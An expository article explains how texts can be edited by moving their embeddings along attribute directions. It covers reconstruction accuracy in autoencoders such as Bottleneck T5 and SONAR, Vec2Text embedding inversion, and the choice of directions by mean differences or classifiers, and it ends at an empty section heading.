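# Editing Text in Latent Space: Changing Length, Sentiment and Topic by Moving an Embedding

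## What it means to edit a text through its embedding

Latent-space text editing changes a piece of writing by changing a list of numbers that represents it. A neural network called the encoder converts the text into this list. A person or a program then adds a second list of numbers, chosen for its association with a property such as brevity or gloom, and another network, the decoder, generates a new text from the sum. The decoder receives neither an instruction nor the original text. Researchers have used the method since at least 2019 to turn negative reviews into positive ones, and have later tried it on tense, length and topic.

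The list of numbers is called an embedding. It has the same length however long the text is, often one or two thousand numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. All the points an encoder could produce make up its latent space, also called its embedding space. A direction is a vector in that space along which some attribute is supposed to increase. If we move any text's embedding a step in the "shorter" direction, the decoder should produce a shorter version of that text.

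Write x for the source text, E for the encoder, D for the decoder and v for the direction. An edit then takes three steps:

1. Encode the text: z = E(x).
2. Move the embedding: z′ = z + αv.
3. Decode the result: x′ = D(z′).

The number α is the edit strength. Doubling it moves the embedding twice as far, and a negative value moves it the opposite way, so a single direction can be used both to shorten and to lengthen a text. *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022) uses k for the same quantity.

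Suppose an embedding had three numbers instead of two thousand, with z = (0.2, −0.5, 0.8) and v = (0.6, 0, −0.8), which has length 1. At α = 0.5, the edited embedding is z′ = z + 0.5v = (0.5, −0.5, 0.4). If moving along v changes an attribute such as the text's length or sentiment, that attribute is represented by the combination of numbers rather than by any one of them.

### Shortening a description of *Diaspora*

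Linus Lee (2023) demonstrated the procedure live in a conference talk, *The Hidden Life of Embeddings*, by editing a short encyclopedia-style description of *Diaspora*, Greg Egan's science fiction novel about post-human artificial intelligences. Lee worked on AI at Notion, which makes note-taking software, and had trained the encoder and decoder himself.

He started without editing the embedding. The encoder turned the description into 2,048 numbers, and the decoder used them to rebuild most of the text, including the title, with small differences in wording and length. He then turned up a control he called blur, which picks random points within some radius of the embedding and decodes them. The results were still recognisably related to the source, but the correct title was gone and the name Greg belonged to a different person.

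Random steps are no use for editing, so he switched to a direction he had computed beforehand by averaging the embeddings of example texts. One push in the "shorter" direction gave slightly shorter descriptions of roughly the same subject, and a bigger push gave even shorter ones. He then copied one of the short versions to another spot on the on-screen canvas, where he could lay variants side by side, and pushed the copy toward more negative sentiment. He did not discuss how the more negative version read.

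A direction can also be used to measure an embedding. Projecting an embedding z onto a direction v measures how far along v it lies. If v has length 1, the result is the dot product z·v. In the three-number example, z·v rises from −0.52 before the edit to −0.02 after it, an increase of exactly α. Lee asked ChatGPT for a pessimistic rewrite of the *Diaspora* passage, embedded both versions and projected them onto several directions. The rewrite lay much farther along "negative sentiment". The two were about level on length and artistic subject matter, and the rewrite had perhaps slightly more elaborate vocabulary. Lee pointed out that the individual values have no unit, so only the comparison is informative. The test is evidence that the embedding registers pessimism, but it doesn't involve the decoder, so it doesn't show that a push along the same direction would make the decoder write pessimistically.

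Lee demonstrated these edits but gave no success rates, such as how often moving an embedding toward "shorter" shortens the text, or how often the edited text keeps the original facts. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Interfacing with AI, with Linus Lee of Notion*, he called the canvas edits "very crude" and said that most of his research prototypes were not good enough to be useful.

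A few good outputs do little to show how well this procedure works. *Towards Generating Long and Coherent Text with Multi-Level Latent Variable Models* (2019) reports an earlier test that added a sentiment vector to the embeddings of negative Yelp reviews. A classifier judged 83.4% of the decoded reviews positive, but this measures only whether the sentiment changed, not whether each review still described the same meal. The paper leaves content-preserving edits to future work.

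In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020) measured both sentiment change and overlap with the source sentence, using Yelp sentences of fewer than 16 words. With their best model, adding or subtracting the sentiment vector once produced the requested sentiment in 36.2% of cases, compared with 73.6% at one and a half times the vector and 91.8% at twice the vector. Over the same range, overlap fell from 40.9 to 18.2 to 7.3 on BLEU, a 100-point score based on shared word sequences. Some of that fall is expected, because changing the sentiment requires changing words. But at double strength, a complaint that the food was "entirely tasteless and slimy" became "the food is gigantic". A demonstration using a carefully chosen strength and sentence could still make this model look excellent.

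### Prompting, interpolation and search

An alternative is to ask a language model for a shorter version. The model processes the source text along with the request, so it can copy any phrase that should stay. In an embedding edit, the decoder has only the vector, so it must rebuild every phrase, even those that should stay the same. An embedding edit has the advantage of a numerical scale, α, which a request like "slightly shorter" lacks, and the same direction can be applied at the same strength to a thousand texts. However, a user can prompt for any change they can put into words, while an embedding edit requires a direction that somebody has already worked out for that attribute.

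Lee preferred the dial to prompting, which he compared to "steering a car from the backseat with a pool noodle". He was thinking particularly of small, cheap models. A year before the talk, in Every's *Linus Lee Is Living With AI* (2022), he had said the goal was tools that felt less like prompts and more like pinch-to-zoom or drag-and-drop. He got his pessimistic *Diaspora* by prompting ChatGPT, which is a little awkward for this view, though using output from his own decoder would have made the projection test circular.

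Interpolation is more similar to editing. Given two texts with embeddings z₁ and z₂, Shen and colleagues decode points of the form tz₁ + (1−t)z₂, with t between 0 and 1, and check whether the output changes gradually from one sentence to the other. Rearranging this gives z₁ + (1−t)(z₂ − z₁), which is the edit formula with z₂ − z₁ as the direction and 1−t as the strength. But moving toward z₂ brings in everything about the second text, including its subject and punctuation, whereas an attribute edit needs a direction that changes only one attribute, such as mood.

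*Optimus* (2020) takes the difference between the embeddings of two example sentences, A and B, and adds it to the embedding of a third, C, so that C changes in the way that turns A into B. The new embedding is z_D = z_B − z_A + z_C. This edits a single attribute only to the extent that A and B differ in that attribute alone.

Lee turned to attribute directions because of the limits of interpolation. An early prototype showed a flat slice of latent space with, for instance, a happy sentence about weddings near one corner and something about dinosaurs near another. Any point on the slice decoded to a blend. Users soon ran out of new places to explore, because most of the changes a writer wants do not lie between two chosen sentences. In the 2023 talk, Lee also made a rough blend by joining the first thousand or so numbers of the *Diaspora* embedding to the remaining numbers from the embedding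 of a short story about a quiet Mediterranean town. The decoder produced readable mixtures. He called this interpolation, but it is splicing, since no number in the result is an average of the two sources.

Similarity search, the most common everyday use of embeddings, needs no decoder. A search system embeds a query, compares the result with stored embeddings and returns the existing text whose embedding is nearest. This works because, as *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) notes, developers train text encoders to give similar texts nearby embeddings. Editing also requires directions that have the same effect across the embedding space, so that moving any text's embedding in the "shorter" direction shortens the text. An encoder can be excellent for search and still have no such direction.

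### Four conditions for an edit to work

An edit can go wrong in the encoder, the direction or the decoder. It succeeds only if four conditions hold. The invented examples below show how each can fail.

1. The embedding must hold the text's content and the attribute. Suppose the source is "The Orkney ferry leaves at 6.40 from pier 3" and the edit should make it more cheerful. The output is "A lovely boat trip to the islands leaves early in the morning!" The cheer arrived, but the time and the pier were never in the vector, so the decoder had nothing to rebuild them from. *Optimus* lists this among its own limitations: a compact vector restricts how much information the model can encode, and long or complex sentences suffer. The attribute itself can also be missing. If an encoder discards capital letters, no movement of its embeddings will turn a text into capitals.

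2. The attribute must vary along much the same direction for all texts. Put more exactly, there has to be one v such that, for nearly any x, the difference between the embedding of a shorter version of x and the embedding of x itself points roughly along v. Say someone computes a "more positive" direction from restaurant reviews. It turns "The soup was cold" into "The soup was delicious". Applied to a hospital note, "The tumour is growing", it gives "The tumour is delicious". Good news in a hospital note differs from good news in a restaurant review, and a single arrow computed from one kind of text misses the other.

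3. Movement along the direction must leave other attributes alone. If angry reviews in the example texts tend to run long, the "negative" direction will carry length along with it, and "The hotel was fine" becomes "The hotel was dreadful, the lift was broken and for two days nobody at the desk would speak to us". The name for this is interference. It has a simple geometric form: if u is a second direction and both u and v have length 1, a step of α along v shifts the projection onto u by α(v·u). With v·u = 0.3 and α = 2, the text moves 0.6 along an attribute nobody asked about. Only perpendicular directions avoid this. For topic edits it is often unclear what "other attributes" even means. In one example from *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026), students who watched yeast through a microscope and blamed temperature for changes in the culture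 turn into students who watch distant galaxies and blame temperature for changes in the measurement. A reader could count the surviving temperature as content well preserved or as a piece of biology the edit missed.

4. The decoder must be able to render the new point. Its training covered the embeddings of real texts, which occupy only part of the latent space, a part often called the manifold. Push "The train was late" hard toward "shorter" and the embedding may land where no real sentence lies, with a result like "The late the the". Real outputs can look much the same. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* also includes an attempt to move a fairy tale toward a legal memorandum, which yielded "contract cannot be enforced because firefly through forged enchanted forest".

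A bad output often fits more than one of these explanations. An easy way to narrow them down is to decode the embedding with α set to 0, because any errors that appear then can't come from the direction. Lee gives a few examples of such round trips in *Bottleneck T5*, the documentation for the family of models he released alongside the talk. A sentence about a quick brown fox comes back word for word, but "My name is Linus" comes back as "I'm named after Linus", a factual error made without any edit. So it makes sense to compare an edited text with the decoder's unedited reconstruction as well as with the original, to separate errors caused by the edit from those already in the reconstruction.

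The *Diaspora* title, by contrast, survived the round trip, so the embedding must have held it, but a random step was enough to lose it. Presumably, changing one novel's title to another moves the embedding very little. Editing along a well-chosen direction also requires a step, and the risk to names and titles depends on how large that step is relative to the blur radius, which Lee did not discuss.

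## Turning an embedding back into text

Systems differ widely in how accurately they reconstruct an unedited text from its embedding. Some reproduce documents of several hundred words exactly, while others produce a different paragraph on roughly the same subject. The error depends partly on the length of the text and the size of the embedding, but the encoder's training objective matters at least as much.

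### From many tokens to one vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder turns a text of n tokens into n vectors, h₁ to hₙ, called token states. Each state depends on the surrounding tokens as well as its own, so "bank" gets a different state in "river bank" and "savings bank". Pooling then reduces the n vectors to one. The simplest kind is mean pooling:

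z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Attention pooling instead takes a weighted average of the token states. The network learns how to set the weights, so it can give a surname more weight than "the". The average can still retain word order, because each state reflects its token's position and neighbours, and training rewards the encoder for storing the order in a form that survives averaging.

In a single-vector autoencoder, z is the bottleneck because it is the decoder's only source of information about the input text. The decoder in an ordinary translation model can use every token state as it writes, through cross-attention. The autoencoder's decoder writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token from z and the tokens so far.

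Training adjusts both networks to reduce the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the source text:

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

A position adds about 0.11 to the loss if the decoder gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. During training the decoder receives the correct preceding tokens, so it can predict much of a text from general patterns in English, without z. In "The ferry leaves from pier 3", however, it can get the 3 only from z. Since the 3 is only one of many tokens in the sum, a model can reach a low average loss and still get numbers and names wrong.

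A denoising autoencoder has the harder task of reconstructing the original text from a corrupted copy, for instance one with some tokens hidden. This training is mainly meant to smooth the latent space, so that nearby points decode to similar texts. It may make editing less faithful, because the decoder learns to supply words that the encoder never received, and readers can't tell from the output alone whether a detail was preserved or plausibly filled in.

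### Bottleneck T5

Lee built his denoising autoencoder on T5, a family of encoder-decoder models. He trained it for one pass over a filtered part of English Wikipedia, with 30% of the tokens masked at random. The model accepts up to 512 tokens, or nearly 400 English words, and uses attention to pool them into an embedding. It comes in four sizes, with embeddings of 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers.

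Cross-attention weights must add up to 1. Because z is the only vector to attend to, it always gets a weight of 1 and contributes the same thing at every step. Bottleneck T5 adds a gate that can change how much z contributes at different points in the text.

The model also rescales every embedding to length 1, including any that a user passes to the decoder, so the decoder's output depends only on the direction of z + αv. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If z and v are perpendicular and both have length 1, the cosine similarity between the edited and original embeddings is 1/√(1 + α²). This is 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = 2, and for very large α every edited embedding is close to v, whatever the original text. Doubling α roughly doubles the movement only when α is small.

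The sample code published with the model picks each token at random from the more likely candidates, in proportion to their probabilities. Two decodings of the same embedding can therefore differ, so encoding and decoding a text once does not reliably show how accurate the model is.

The documentation includes an example in which a promotional sentence about Notion is embedded and then decoded. The original claim that readers can "run an entire company" in the software becomes a claim that they can "spend time" there. Lee warns that technical, conversational or otherwise unconventional text may come out worse than encyclopedic text because it differs from the training data.

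### SONAR and OmniSONAR

In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) describe a much larger project at Meta that covers 200 languages with one encoder and one decoder. They started from a translation model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, and gave the decoder only the mean of the token states instead of the states themselves. The resulting vector has 1,024 numbers (*How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?*, 2024).

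The training combined three losses:

L = L_translation + 0.1 L_alignment + 0.01 L_denoising

The translation loss is the cross-entropy above, with the text in another language as the target. The alignment loss is the squared distance between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation. The denoising loss trains the decoder to restore a corrupted sentence in its own language. Duquenne and colleagues also trained versions with other combinations of losses, and scored them on reconstruction and search. The reconstruction score is spBLEU, a form of BLEU that counts word pieces, averaged over the 200 languages. In the search test, the program has to find a sentence's English translation among decoys with a changed name, number or causal relation.

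| Training losses | Reconstruction (spBLEU) | Search errors with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% |
| Translation + plain autoencoding | 94.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation + denoising | 41.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation + alignment | 27.2 | 14.3% |
| All three losses (SONAR) | 32.4 | 15.2% |
| SONAR with further decoder training | 41.7 | 15.2% |

Plain autoencoding raised the reconstruction score from 28.6 to 94.6 without enlarging the vector, so a vector of this size can hold nearly all the wording of a sentence. But a sentence and its translation no longer lay close together in the resulting space. Duquenne and colleagues chose the version organised by meaning. That version is probably better for editing too, since a direction should work on sentences that differ in wording, but it reconstructs text less accurately.

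For the last row, Duquenne and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained only the decoder. They gave it random points between the embedding of a sentence and that of its translation, and trained it to produce the translation. The embeddings did not change, so the extra 9.3 points must have come from better decoding.

The output looks better than a BLEU score of 41.7 suggests. In one long English sentence about a professor of medicine who comments on diabetes research, SONAR kept his name, university, city and both his posts, but changed "cautioned" to "warned", "chair" to "chairman" and "early days" to "early stages". BLEU counts all three changes as errors, even though they preserve the content. A reader who also wants the style preserved might still object.

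Reconstruction can also look better than it should because, as Duquenne and colleagues point out, the decoder's own language modelling may restore information that the embedding lacks. For example, Dalhousie University is in Halifax, so a decoder that has produced "Dalhousie" might well produce "Halifax" without any help from the embedding. The search test avoids this because it involves no decoder. In about 85% of cases the true translation was nearer than every decoy, so the embeddings usually encode names and numbers. They also encode length. *SPARTA* (2025) found one coordinate that falls almost linearly as a text gets longer.

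Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) present OmniSONAR, Meta's successor to SONAR, in *Omnilingual SONAR*. They started with a large language model instead of a translation model and trained it to translate before adding the single-vector bottleneck. They combined the translation loss with a contrastive loss, which pulls a sentence's embedding toward that of its translation and pushes it away from those of other sentences, including synthetic near-misses. They then trained new encoders to reproduce the finished space for 4,200 language varieties. On SONAR's 200 languages, OmniSONAR's search error was half that of the best earlier model.

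The OmniSONAR decoder also beat much larger language models at translating Bible text from 1,560 languages into English, by 15 points on chrF++, a 100-point score based mainly on shared character sequences. This is good evidence that the vector preserves a sentence's meaning. It is weaker evidence that the vector preserves wording, because a sentence can be translated correctly in many ways. Wording matters for editing because someone who edits an English paragraph usually wants the untouched phrases back exactly.

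SONAR and Bottleneck T5 can give very different results even though both use vectors with 1,024 dimensions. SONAR reconstructed a short paragraph about three text models, two with 1,024 dimensions and one with 1,536, and changed little besides "encoded" to "coded". Bottleneck T5 renamed the models "SONAR2, TomatoBox, and Text4Loaded" and changed the figures to "1025 pixels" and 536. Lee warns about technical text like this, so the comparison puts his model at a disadvantage. On another paragraph, SONAR kept nearly every word but reversed a statement. The source explained that a user can embed a text in French and decode it in English, but the reconstruction had the text decoded into French and encoded into English.

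### Inverting an embedding model that has no decoder

Most embedding models are built for search and come without a decoder. Turning their embeddings back into text, a task called embedding inversion, requires training one afterwards. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which repeats earlier inversion experiments, defines the goal as recovering a text approximately equal to the original. Most of the research treats inversion as a privacy risk because companies store embeddings of private documents. Inversion matters for editing because it gives evidence of how much of a text the embedding retains.

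*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, Vec2Text, which uses two networks built on T5. The first takes the target embedding e and generates an initial guess at the text. The original embedding model then embeds this guess to give a second embedding, ê. The second network, the corrector, takes e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and generates a revised text. This cycle can run 50 times. The most thorough version keeps several candidates at each round, giving priority to those whose embeddings are closest to e.

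Morris and colleagues show the process on a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the wrong birth date and town. The second had him born on 18 August in "Egeland", the third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. The second guess's embedding already had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target despite the wrong date and town, so comparing embeddings can miss factual errors in an edited text.

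On 32-token passages embedded with GTR-base, a search model with 768-dimensional embeddings, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised exact matches to 40.6%, and keeping several candidates raised them to 92.0%. The embedding was the same throughout, so a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is missing. A better decoder may recover it. Correction relied heavily on feedback from re-embedding. In a comparison without the search over candidates, a corrector with this feedback reached 52.0% after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2% for one without it.

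Morris and colleagues inverted 1,536-dimensional embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of up to 32 tokens and 8.0% of texts of up to 128 tokens. They also inverted GTR-base embeddings of clinical notes with invented names, recovering 89.2% of the full names but only 26.0% of the notes word for word.

Vec2Text is awkward to use for editing because it searches for a text whose embedding matches the target, and after an edit there may be no such text. It is also sensitive to small displacements. When Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate, BLEU fell to 13% of its former value, although retrieval with the noisy embeddings was only about 2% worse. They had trained the corrector on clean embeddings and note that training with noise might help.

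Lee used a simpler method to turn OpenAI's embeddings into text. He trained a linear adapter, in effect a single matrix W, to map an OpenAI embedding e to a point We in the space of his own autoencoder, then used his existing decoder to turn that point into text. A linear map can only rotate, stretch and combine coordinates, so its partial success suggests that the two spaces arrange texts in related ways. If so, an editing direction found in one space could be carried over to the other.

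The reconstructions varied in accuracy. A two-sentence description of Lee's research came back word for word, but "My name is Linus Lee" came back as "My name is Lee Lin", and a sentence about Miley Cyrus shoplifting came back with Sheryl Crow's name in place of hers. Lee also took a passage about unicorns in the Andes that spoke perfect English and decoded its embedding five times. In one version the unicorns could speak English, and in another they showed no sign of it. He ran a control for some surface features. A lower-case source gave a lower-case reconstruction, and when he removed the feature from the source, it disappeared from the output too. So the feature came from the embedding, and the decoder wasn't just adding it by default.

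Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied Vec2Text to newer commercial models. They tested texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 in each of five categories, and allowed at most five rounds of correction with no search over candidates. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. From Mistral's mistral-embed, they recovered 31.6%, 18.5%, 9.9% and 7.0%, respectively. These rates are lower than the best from 2023, but the attack was much weaker, so they aren't evidence that newer embeddings retain less information.

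Some of that success may not come from the embeddings. Many health questions follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which a decoder could learn to produce without using the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they did not run the attack with a missing or shuffled embedding, which would have shown how often the decoder recovers a text without the correct one. When they had a language model paraphrase the general instructions, exact recovery from the OpenAI embeddings fell from 24.5% to 19.8%, so texts with similar meanings can apparently differ in how well they are recovered.

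### Why paragraphs are harder than sentences

Even with the same accuracy per token, longer texts score lower on exact match because one wrong token makes the whole text fail. If each token independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 32-token text comes out perfect 72% of the time and a 128-token text 28% of the time.

This accounts for only part of the drop in the OpenAI results. The texts in the shorter set averaged 31.8 tokens, so a 60.9% success rate corresponds to about 98.5% accuracy per token. At that accuracy, the longer set, which averaged 80.9 tokens, should have had about 28% exact matches, but Morris and colleagues measured 8.0%. The estimate is rough, because errors aren't independent and each length had its own trained model, but Vec2Text does seem to recover individual tokens less reliably from longer texts. BLEU, which gives partial credit, also fell, from 95.5 on questions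 averaging 16 tokens to 59.6 on web passages of 72 tokens and 14.5 on news articles cut to 128.

*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) tests the effect of length more cleanly. Mamba is a type of language model that stores what it has read in a hidden state of fixed size. The study trained a separate autoencoder for each of seven lengths from 4 to 256 tokens and tested each only on texts of its own length, which ruled out a mismatch between training and test lengths. Word overlap with the source still fell sharply as texts grew longer.

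A single vector can hold enough information to reproduce a paragraph, so its fixed size may not fully explain why detail is lost. In *Memory Tokens* (2025), an optimiser adjusts one input vector until a language model reproduces a particular text, and this works word for word on passages of about 200 tokens. But each text needs its own optimisation, and nothing in that process places similar texts near each other or gives their differences a common direction. An encoder for editing has to produce the vector in one pass and also organise the space in this way, and detail is lost under those constraints.

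Another reason for search models to drop detail is that the topic of a long passage usually matters more for retrieval than its exact figures. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* similarly conjectures, to explain its own results, that embeddings of longer texts discard more. Its method needs no decoder trained for the particular embedding model. As texts grew from 16 to 128 tokens, cosine similarity to the target fell from 80.6 to 72.7 on a 100-point scale. Word overlap stayed near 50 throughout, but the method recovered only about half the words even in short texts, so it had less detail to lose on long ones.

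### Several vectors per paragraph

If one vector is too few, the encoder can produce more. *PLANNER* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) represents a paragraph of up to 512 tokens by 16 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. These vectors are the encoder's first 16 token states, which the decoder treats as the opening tokens of its text. Using the last 16 states, or 16 at regular intervals, makes little difference. All three choices gave a BLEU between 79 and 80 on hotel reviews, so the encoder apparently learns to put the content in whichever states the decoder receives.

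The number of vectors matters more. BLEU was 57.9 with 8 vectors, 79.6 with 16 and 82.3 with 32, so the second doubling helped much less than the first. Zhang and colleagues settled on 16. They also replaced 30% of the input tokens during training, which reduced accuracy somewhat but made the space smoother.

A review of a bad stay at a Las Vegas hotel shows what a BLEU of around 80 means for a reader. The reconstruction keeps almost all the complaints, including the missing maid service, the rotten smell of the water and the thin walls, in the same order and the same angry tone. But it changes "36 hours at mandalay" to 36 hours at the airport, puts the bathrooms in the lobby instead of the casino, and says the phone rang when the original says it "blinked and blinked". A sentiment classifier would give both versions the same label, even though the reconstruction has lost the hotel's name.

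Near-perfect copying takes a much larger embedding. LLMAE, the autoencoder in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, uses 256 vectors of 896 numbers each for up to 1,024 tokens, or 224 numbers per token at full length. PLANNER uses 32 per token at its maximum length, and the 1,024-dimensional Bottleneck T5 uses two. The better version of LLMAE reproduced 97.4% of news documents verbatim at 1,024 tokens. At an earlier training stage, cutting the vectors from 256 to 64 reduced verbatim copies from 92.8% to none.

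Extra vectors complicate editing somewhat. A direction becomes a set of vectors, one for each position, and is added as before. But the fifth vector may hold the opening complaint in one review and the price in another, so averaging over many reviews would mix the two. High fidelity doesn't guarantee good edits either, since LLMAE has high fidelity and still produced the garbled fairy-tale contract.

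### Measuring the error at α = 0

Because reconstruction varies this much, results for edited texts mean little until we know how well the same system reconstructs those texts without edits. We should measure this with the same decoding settings as the edits, and decode each embedding several times if the decoder samples at random.

Measuring reconstruction quality takes more than one score. Under exact match, a missing comma and a ruined document both count as failures. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* notes that BLEU, by contrast, barely separates a perfect copy from one with a single wrong word at scores above 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper adds word edit distance, the share of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to restore the source. In one experiment, increasing the number of vectors in the smaller LLMAE from 256 to 1,024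 raised the share of verbatim copies from 53.6% to 70.0%, but it also raised average word edit distance from 1.8% to 84.5%, so the remaining failures must have been severe. None of these scores measures errors in names and numbers separately, so those need their own count.

Suppose a hundred reviews each name a hotel, and 20 of the names are wrong after the embeddings are moved toward "more positive". If 15 were already wrong at α = 0, the autoencoder causes most of the errors, and a different direction would hardly help. If none were wrong at α = 0, the errors come from the direction or its strength. The attribute also needs to be measured at α = 0, because an autoencoder that tends to drop clauses will shorten texts without any edit, and that shortening would otherwise be wrongly attributed to the "shorter" direction.

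## Finding a direction and choosing how far to move

Even when an autoencoder reconstructs texts well, an edit can be no better than its direction v and its strength α. The usual way to find v is to collect texts that have an attribute and texts that lack it, average the embeddings of each group, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ E(xᵢ⁺) − (1/M) Σⱼ E(xⱼ⁻)

The mean-difference direction is the mean embedding of the N texts x⁺ that have the attribute, minus the mean embedding of the M texts x⁻ that lack it. If the attribute is brevity, each short text also has a subject, such as ferries or soup. These subjects mostly cancel in the subtraction if the long texts cover the same range of subjects, which leaves brevity.

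How well they cancel depends on the number of examples. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) applies the same formula to a language model's internal vectors, using 50 texts with the attribute and 50 without. For embeddings of length 1, two groups of 50 independent texts leave a random error in v of length up to about √(2/50), or 0.2. If the true averages are 0.3 apart, v could have a cosine similarity of only 0.83 to the true difference, and much of each edit would be noise. With 5,000 texts in each group, the error shrinks to 0.02 and the similarity rises above 0.99.

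### From word pairs to groups of texts

The idea comes from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so a single vector might turn any male word into its female counterpart.

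How well this generalizes depends on the words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word embeddings, scored 75% on analogy tests of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" but less than 30% on a larger benchmark.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, argue that the standard analogy test is flawed because it mixes up two kinds of regularity. One is that the steps from countries to capitals point in similar directions even when the pairs are wrong, such as France with London and China with Ottawa. The other is that a regular transformation links the correct pairs, such as France with Paris and China with Beijing. They still conclude that several popular word embeddings encode linguistic regularities.

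The mean-difference direction, v, doesn't depend on how the texts are paired. If we have N long texts and a shortened version of each, the average of the N individual differences between their embeddings equals the difference between the two group averages, so shuffling the shortened versions leaves v unchanged. This means v can point from long texts to short ones on average, even if no long text's own shortened version lies in that direction from it.

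Suppose shortening one text changes its embedding by (1, 3) and shortening another changes its embedding by (1, −3). The mean difference, v, is (1, 0). Both shortened versions lie farther along v than their originals, but moving either original by v misses its shortened version by 3. Collecting more texts wouldn't help if their differences disagree in the same way. With matched pairs, we can check for this problem by measuring the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and v, which is only 0.32 for both pairs here.

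*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines the ideal case exactly. A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ in only one concept. A model encodes that concept linearly if the difference between the vectors of every such pair is a positive multiple of the same unit vector u. This is the second of the four conditions for an edit, except that it must hold for every text instead of nearly any text. The multiples can differ between pairs, so even a perfectly linear attribute may need a different α for each text.

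The sentence analogy in *Optimus* applies the word-pair method to sentences, but takes its direction from a single pair. Averaging over many pairs removes differences specific to any one pair, which is the main reason to prefer group averages.

### Using a classifier's direction instead

A linear classifier also yields a direction. It computes a score w·z + b for each embedding z and predicts that the text has the attribute if the score is above zero. The vector w is perpendicular, or normal, to the boundary between the two predictions. The score rises fastest along w, so w is a natural candidate for v. Logistic regression, a common way to train such a classifier, chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy between its predicted probabilities and the true labels.

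The mean difference also defines a linear classifier, which assigns each point to the group with the closer average. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) includes it among the classifiers it compares, under the alternative name "nearest centroid". Both methods therefore give the normal vector of a linear classifier, but the trained classifier has usually been fitted more closely to the labels.

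Editing with a mean difference works only if the steps from source to target are roughly parallel. A classifier requires only a flat boundary with the source texts on one side and the target texts on the other. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) uses this weaker assumption. In that work, the steps between related words were diverse, but a boundary could still bring out the regularities. A classifier can therefore succeed even when no single step works for every text, so its success does not guarantee that an edit will work.

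The directions can also disagree when the attribute is perfectly linear. For example, embeddings of restaurant reviews might have two coordinates, where the first rises with both praise and length and the second rises with length alone. Positive and negative reviews are equally long on average, so their mean embeddings differ by (1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, and they have a correlation of 0.95 because both track length.

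If the values follow bell curves, the mean-difference direction classifies only 69% of the reviews correctly, because variation in length obscures the differences in praise. The best linear classifier uses a multiple of (1, −0.95). It subtracts the length coordinate from the mixed one, leaving mostly praise, and classifies about 95% correctly. But editing along this direction lowers the length coordinate by 0.95 for every unit added to the other, so the reviews get shorter as they become more positive. The mean difference therefore gives a cleaner edit, even though the classifier's direction is far better for detecting sentiment.

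Something similar can happen in real models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projected a language model's internal vectors onto the line through the two group means. In some cases, the groups overlapped considerably along that line, although a linear classifier separated them fairly well.

The mean difference and the classifier's vector w also differ in length. For matched pairs, the mean difference is the constant shift that brings the source embeddings closest to their targets, measured by total squared distance, so adding it once moves a text by a typical amount. The length of w reflects how sharply the classifier's probability changes near the boundary. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that a classifier's vector could point in about the same direction as the ideal shift and still be much shorter. The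 paper also examines principal component analysis, which picks the direction along which the pair differences vary most. An edit needs the direction the pairs share, but this method can pick one along which they differ from one another.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, makes a theoretical case for the mean difference δ. Suppose part of a model computes a linear score for the attribute, β·z + a. A step of length 1 along u changes the score by β·u. The best direction would be β itself, but we normally don't know β. However, if the score predicts our labels better than a constant guess, as judged by any of the usual classification losses, then β must have a positive dot product with δ. Otherwise texts with the attribute would score no higher on average than texts without it, and a constant guess would do at least as well.

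So a step along δ raises the score for every possible β, while a step in any direction that isn't a multiple of δ lowers it for some possible β. In this worst-case sense, δ is the best choice.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the change in the attribute, not its size, so the change could still be tiny. It also doesn't cover what else changes along with the attribute. And it assumes a linear score, whereas a decoder that writes paragraphs is at best roughly linear over small steps. Still, it is a reasonable argument for trying the mean difference first when we have noisy labels and little idea how the decoder uses the embedding.

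### When the examples differ in more than one way

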